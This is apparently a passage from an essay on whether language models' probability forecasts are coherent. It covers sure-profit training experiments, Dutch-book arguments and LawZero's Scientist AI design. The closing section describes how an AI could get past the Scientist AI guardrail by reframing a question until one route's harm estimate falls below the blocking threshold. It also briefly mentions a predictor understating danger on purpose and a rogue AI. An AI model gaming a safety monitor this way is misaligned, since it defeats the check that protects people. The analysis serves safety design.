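For the third experiment, Dragonevskiy added a term for the squared error of the model's answers on traded claims whose truth he knew. He left out claims about invented things, where 50% is a reasonable answer. With this term, the penalty still removed almost all of the profit on negations, and the model answered questions of fact slightly better than the version trained on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs counted as stable, the minimum needed to pass.

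The calibration term may not be the only thing that prevented collapses. In this experiment Dragonevskiy also reduced the penalty's weight, saved the model every 200 steps, and kept the version with the best mix of accuracy and coherence on separate test questions. Four further runs at the original weight also did well, but the version kept from each was chosen in the same way. Choosing the best version could hide a collapse later in a run.

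He tested the calibration term without the penalty in the fifth experiment. It lowered the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, because a model that learns that a claim is true and its negation false also learns to answer the two consistently. Adding the penalty lowered the profit to 0.0015. The calibration term alone did not reduce the profit from conflicts between formats, which was 0.137, compared with 0.116 for training on facts only, so reducing those conflicts required the penalty.

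Unlike ArbitrageForecaster's correction on negation, the penalty did not make the model worse on the untrained checks that Dragonevskiy tried. Fine-tuning on facts alone raised the profit on transitive comparisons from 0.004 to 0.020, while fine-tuning with the penalty and calibration term lowered it to 0.0015. The drop is surprising because his theory predicts that training against bettors who combine two claims should not help with relations among three. In the second experiment, the profit on conjunctions, which also involve three claims, stayed at about 0.07 after training.

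He repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, over six runs with the full method. The mean profit on negations fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and the profit between formats halved. He also tested a negation that was not used in training, "it is false that" instead of "it is not the case that". The median profit was 0.005, far below the 0.126 of the model trained on facts only, but well above the near-zero figure for the trained wording. So some of what the model learned about negation carried over to a new phrase, and some was specific to the trained wording.

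### A bettor that has to find the bets

In these experiments, Dragonevskiy wrote the formulas for the profitable bets himself. This isn't possible for ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations. In the fourth experiment, he replaced the formulas with a small neural network that had to learn how to divide its budget among eight pairs of claims. Four pairs were genuine, and the other four were decoys that can never give a sure profit, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim.

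The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features such as negation words and the number of words the claims shared. The share of its budget that it put on genuine pairs rose from about half to 75%. The model trained against it became as coherent as the one trained with the exact formulas and answered 84% of the factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on chain questions was lower, averaging 74%, and varied more between runs.

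### Larger models and extreme confidence

The method was less stable on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The penalty cut the profit on negations from 0.118, in the model trained on facts alone, to zero, and roughly halved the profit between formats. But one of the four runs collapsed and got only 51% of the factual questions right. Dragonevskiy later tried a smaller penalty and, separately, a stronger calibration term, with two runs each. None of these four runs collapsed, but four are too few to show that either change solves the problem.

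He also went back to the original seven-billion-parameter model, which had looked almost perfectly coherent within a single format before any of his training. On every type of check, about nine in ten or more of its answers were above 95% or below 5%. A model this confident can pass checks on paraphrases, conjunctions and comparisons whether or not it is right. By contrast, SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from another family, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

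Some of the apparent improvement in coherence from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the larger ones may therefore be a rise in confidence. Dragonevskiy concludes that his profit measure can't distinguish greater coherence from greater confidence.

All of his questions came from templates about facts such as capital cities and heights. He has not tested the trained models on free text, and the training did not involve future events, so the experiments can't show whether the penalty would improve a forecaster.

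### Other rewards for consistency

Dragonevskiy's calibration term ties a model's answers to known facts. Another way to prevent a collapse is to hold some answers fixed. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a reward for models that apply several rules to a case and give an overall verdict. The reward depends on whether the verdict agrees with the original model's answers to separate queries about each rule. Those answers come from a frozen copy, so the model can't earn the reward by changing them. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting from the original on questions about single rules. This approach preserves the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

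*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model for describing its own behaviour accurately. The model simulates flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and must also state that chance. The reward is the log-probability of the simulated flips under the stated chance. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 70% gives a reward of −61 and stating 50% gives −69. The reward does not depend on the true chance of heads, so a model that simulated a coin wrongly could still score well by describing that simulation accurately.

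Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, study consistency over time. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. A coherent model's probabilities may change as it reads its own answers, but not in a direction we could predict beforehand. If the model gave option A 60% at the start and 50% on average later, a bettor could gain on average by selling a bet on A at 0.60 and buying it back at an average price of 0.50.

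The model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced this drift by putting a few answers from separate sessions into the prompt. They also fine-tuned models with a loss that penalises drift, to make the probabilities stable from the start. These methods improved calibration without lowering accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests.

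Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded their forecaster for predicting events rather than for consistency, also had to guard against uninformative answers. The model gives an answer and its confidence *q*, and the Brier-style part of the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, its average reward is at most 0.01, compared with zero for declaring no confidence. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward of 1 for each right answer cut this to about 4% and made the model more accurate.

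Their main text reports that this training lowered the market-maker profit on Paleka and colleagues' 2028 questions by 44%, but the detailed results in the appendix give 15%. The profit fell on most of the checks but rose by 46% on negation, one of the simplest logical relations, so training a forecaster on outcomes can make some of its forecasts less coherent.

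## Does a sure profit reveal bad reasoning or only inconsistent answers?

Training and correction can reduce the sure profit a bettor could make from a model's forecasts, but whether that is an improvement depends on whether the profit revealed bad reasoning or only inconsistent answers. Philosophers have debated this question about people since Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability* (1926). With language models, it is also unclear whether the numbers they state express beliefs at all.

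### Losing money

Taken literally, a sure profit shows that the forecaster stands to lose money. Ramsey wrote that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could be exploited by "a cunning bettor". But nobody can bet against a chatbot at its stated probabilities, and anyone offered such bets can refuse them.

*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) explains when an incoherent bettor can refuse a sure loss. Someone who gives 60% to each of two rival parties loses only if she decides on each bet separately. If she considers both offers together, she can see that she would pay 0.60 for bets that return 0.50, and decline them, though her degrees of belief are still incoherent. Rabinowicz concludes that a Dutch book supports only the conditional advice to obey the laws of probability if you are going to make your decisions one at a time. He adds that people often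 have to decide this way when offers arrive over months or years, because few of us can settle all our future choices in advance.

A language model that answers different users in separate sessions never processes the offers together, so Rabinowicz's argument applies more fully to a deployed model than to most people.

The loss doesn't require a cunning bettor either. Suppose two managers at a firm ask the same chatbot about a threatened strike. One asks how likely the strike is, and the other asks how likely it is that work will continue. Both get the answer 60%, so each thinks it a good buy to pay 0.55 for a contract that pays one unit in the case they asked about. They can buy from two sellers who don't know about each other. The firm pays 1.10 in total and gets back 1.00, whether or not there is a strike.

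A conflict between two answers causes a sure loss only if someone acts on both, though. Most users ask one question and act on one answer, so only an error in that answer can hurt them.

### One thing valued in two ways

Just before he mentioned the bettor, Ramsey also wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the form in which someone offered the options, which he called absurd. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later built on this idea. On his reading, a Dutch book illustrates that the forecaster values the same thing in two ways, a fault that exists even if no bettor ever appears.

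The clearest case is a model that gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another, because the problem is visible without any theory of betting. The two-party example is less clear. Two half-unit bets, one on each party, are together worth exactly 0.50. The forecaster values each bet at 0.30, and we get 0.60 for the pair only by adding those separate prices. A critic can say that the forecaster values the pair at 0.50, which is unusual but not contradictory.

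The critic's reply is somewhat convincing for prices but much less so for forecasts. People often value two goods together at less than the sum of their separate values, but a model that gives each of two rival parties an average 60% chance of winning must be miscalibrated about at least one of them.

A sure profit doesn't show why the answers conflict. A model that overlooks the word "not" and a model that forms a new opinion in every session can produce the same pair of answers and the same profit of 0.10. Even a model that reasons well from what it was shown can give conflicting answers if a search tool returns different articles in the two sessions.

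### Coming closer to coherence

No real forecaster is fully coherent, since that would require certainty about every logical truth. A yes-or-no test of coherence would therefore not distinguish GPT-OSS-120B from Mistral Small 3.2, although the sure profits a bettor could make from them differ about a hundredfold.

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue in *Why be (approximately) coherent?* (2017) that reasoners who can never be coherent still benefit from coming closer to coherence. Staffel develops this view in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019).

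Lowering the sure profit is guaranteed to improve accuracy if the forecaster moves its answers along the straight line to the nearest coherent point. By the geometry behind the accuracy theorem, every step along that line lowers the total squared error in every possible world. Moving a given fraction of the way also lowers the capped-stake profit by at least that fraction, because the profit is a convex function of the answers and is zero at the end of the line. Other changes to the answers can also lower the profit, but they aren't guaranteed to improve accuracy.

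| Answers for the two parties | Capped-stake profit | Squared error if the Democrats win | Squared error if the Republicans win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% and 55% | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 60% and 45% | 0.025 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Answers of 60% and 45% offer a bettor less sure profit than answers of 55% and 55%, but they are less accurate if the Republicans win. So a developer can't conclude from a fall in sure profit that a model's forecasts have become more accurate, or even that their worst-case accuracy has improved, because both depend on how the answers changed.

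The graded view also needs a way to tell which of two forecasters is closer to coherence. Staffel argued in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) that we should measure a person's overall incoherence. The market-maker profit comes closer to this than the capped-stake profit does, because it adds up separate conflicts.

### Are language models bound to be exploitable?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence is built into language models because they work by predicting the next word. When asked for a probability, a model predicts which number is likely to come next in the text, which Goldstein thinks is fundamentally different from estimating how likely the event is.

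His example has two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model is unsure which of three hypotheses about their chances is right.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

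Each hypothesis is coherent. But if the model always gives the most probable number, it answers 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because the second and third hypotheses agree on "A or B" and together have more weight than the first. At those prices it would buy $100 bets on A and on B for $70 in total and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would give the weighted average for each question, and those answers are coherent. If the model instead picks a number at random according to the weights, it will also contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

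The argument works only if the model spreads its probability widely over the numbers it could state, with no hypothesis getting more than half the weight. Goldstein thinks a model is unlikely to compute the average internally and then put nearly all its probability on that answer, because training discourages extreme predictions about the next word and text about probabilities is as varied as any other text.

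The tests described earlier suggest that this happens. GPT-OSS-120B almost always repeated the same number on the stock questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol's separate answers agreed on problems that stated every probability. Models now usually reason before they answer, and a calculation in that reasoning can leave only one sensible number to write. Goldstein has found one way a model can become incoherent, but has not proved that every language model must be.

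### Do the stated numbers express beliefs?

Goldstein also doubts that language models have beliefs. Many philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these give the best explanation of what it does. People are often incoherent, but we can explain most of their behaviour by what they believe and want, and treat the rest as noise or particular biases. Goldstein thinks a language model's behaviour is better explained by saying that it produces words according to their probabilities.

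How much this matters depends on how common the incoherence is, a question Goldstein leaves to further research. His argument is stronger for Mistral Small 3.2 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers to the stock questions were almost coherent.

Some researchers look for a model's beliefs inside it instead. Hofweber and colleagues (2024) use the probability the model gives to answering "yes" when asked whether a claim is true. Others train a classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether it represents a sentence as true, and sometimes find that the model asserts a sentence it represents as false. Goldstein replies that these internal states don't function as beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to select actions.

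There is also evidence that models do not reliably act on the probabilities they state. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these did not fully explain the models' choices. A model might therefore refuse the bets in a Dutch book planned from its stated probabilities. Rabinowicz points out a related difficulty with people. We usually justify inferring people's beliefs from their bets by assuming that they maximise expected value, but this may not be true of the incoherent people the argument is about.

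Goldstein allows that a model could be coherent within one conversation, since it can see its earlier answers and make the next one fit. We might then say that each conversation has its own beliefs, even if the underlying model has none. He suggests that people could drain a rogue AI's resources by offering it choices that exploit its incoherence, but he accepts that an AI that can see its earlier choices might avoid the trap.

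The sure profit can test a model's answers whether or not the model has beliefs. A weather service's website has no beliefs, but the service would still be faulty if one page gave a 60% chance of rain and another gave a 60% chance of a dry day for the same date.

### Defining understanding by the absence of sure profit

Dragonevskiy makes a much stronger claim for the test, that it measures understanding. He starts from the view, associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom, that the meaning of an expression lies in the inferences it allows. For example, part of understanding "taller" is accepting that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. By Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines at most k related claims can make a sure profit above ε from its answers. This definition depends on a list of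 inference rules and a set of question formats.

The sure-profit test can be applied to a single word or phrase by counting only the bets that depend on it. By this standard, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model understands "capital of" but not "higher than", because a trader could typically profit from its answers about mountains but not from its answers about capital cities.

That result is hard to accept, because the median profit against the same model was zero on "older than", which follows the same pattern of inferences as "higher than". More likely, the model had information about people's ages but not about the heights of mountains. A person can understand the word "higher" without knowing which of two mountains is higher. The fault in the model's answers was in how it handled missing information.

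Dragonevskiy acknowledges several limits. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat, and accepts everything that follows, offers a trader no sure profit. Someone who answers 50% to everything can also avoid many of the bets. The bets test only how claims relate to one another, so if readers think understanding also requires a connection between words and the world, he asks them to take his definition as covering only the inferential part.

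The definition also ignores where the coherence comes from. Suppose an ordinary program adjusts a model's conflicting answers to the nearest coherent ones. A bettor could no longer make a sure profit from the combined system, so the definition would count it as understanding, although the model has learned nothing. Conversely, people who understand the word "and" still often rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. The sure profit works better as a measure of one skill that understanding normally brings than as a definition of understanding.

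### Telling reasoning from surface agreement

A model can pass a consistency check because it has learned that check. Dragonevskiy tried a new wording for "not" after training, which is a useful safeguard, but his test claims still came from the same families of templates as his training claims. A harder test would train a model on some types of relation, such as negation and paraphrase, and test it on a different type, such as conditional questions. Paleka and colleagues' correction for negation would have failed such a test, since it doubled the profit on conditional questions.

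A model can also easily agree with itself if it sees its earlier answers, so each question needs a separate session. Potash's test does this. To keep coherence from being too easy, he used only questions whose correct probabilities lay between 10% and 90% and whose answers depended noticeably on the hidden factor. If a newspaper's reliability made no difference to whether a plant would close, a model could ignore the newspaper and still pass.

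That selection does not catch a model that answers 50% to everything, so a test should also score how informative the answers are. Dragonevskiy uses a score based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 for an answer of 50%, about 0.53 for 90%, and 1 for complete certainty. High scores aren't always good, so it is more useful to check whether the score falls when the model has no basis for an answer. SmolLM3's score fell for claims about invented things, while the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's stayed close to 1.

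A test could also let a model give a range. A model with little idea of the answer might buy a bet at 0.20 but sell it only at 0.80. As Dragonevskiy notes, following the statistician Peter Walley, a bettor can't make a sure profit if at least one coherent set of probabilities fits inside all the ranges. But a model could avoid any sure loss by always giving a range of 0 to 1, so the test would have to reward narrow ranges and penalise unjustified ones. Dragonevskiy conjectures that these two incentives would lead to ranges whose width reflects the model's uncertainty, but he has not yet tested this.

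Fixed lists of questions miss some weak spots, so a test also needs an adversary, such as the problem-writing model that Andrews proposes. The adversary should not be the bettor that the forecasting model trained against, because the model may have learned that bettor's habits. Dragonevskiy would also exclude that bettor, and would freeze the question formats and the linear program before the test.

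A bettor that searches widely will also profit from mistakes in the test. Dragonevskiy's bets between question formats exposed three errors in how he read the models' answers that his automatic filter had missed. In one case, answers to numbered multiple-choice questions barely correlated with answers in the other formats, and an irrelevant opening sentence could reverse the multiple-choice answers. A person therefore has to check each profitable bet before counting it against the model.

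### A system that depends on coherence

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is designing an AI system called Scientist AI that relies heavily on coherence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as a system that understands the world without preferring one outcome to another. It could answer scientific questions and judge whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

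The central component in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. It is meant to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of probabilities and a body of data. Training removes inconsistencies using only those starting probabilities and a fixed dataset. It never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses a prediction, so the Predictor has no direct incentive to steer events.

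The data must first be prepared so that a sentence from the internet, such as "the Earth is flat", becomes a record that a certain source made the claim at a certain time. Whether the Earth is flat is then a separate question, which the Predictor has to answer from all the evidence. This step is meant to prevent the two earlier problems, a coherent believer in a flat Earth and a model whose answers depend on which authors' style the question resembles. Bengio and colleagues state what the step must achieve but do not give a finished method for it.

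Bengio and colleagues also use consistency in their argument for safety. To cause harm on purpose, a Predictor would have to understate the danger on many related questions in a coordinated way. They argue that such patterns are very rare among the Predictors that training could start from, and that training does not favour them. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The proof doesn't cover unintended errors or misuse of the system.

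Goldstein's argument about next-word prediction doesn't apply directly to this design, because the Predictor outputs a probability instead of writing a number as text. But Bengio and colleagues expect its direct answers to be incoherent sometimes, so they add an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely each statement is and how likely the answer would be if that statement were true, and the system averages the results. Potash points out that a well-trained Predictor should give the same probability this way as it does directly.

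If the two routes disagree, the answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. This matters most when the system acts as a guardrail that blocks an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with staying silent. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the chance of harm from staying silent is 1%. If the direct route puts the chance of harm from an output at 2.4%, the increase is 0.89 and the guardrail allows it. If the other route gives 3.2%, the increase is 1.19 and the guardrail blocks it. An AI could therefore get an output approved by trying different ways of framing the question until one passed.

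The 0.3 gap between the routes is about the size of the lasting gaps Potash found for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither model had Scientist AI's training, so his results show how models behave before that training, not how the finished system would behave.

A Predictor whose two routes always agreed could still let harmful actions through. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to what the data support, so if the data contain too little about a hazard, both routes will give the same underestimate of the probability of harm.
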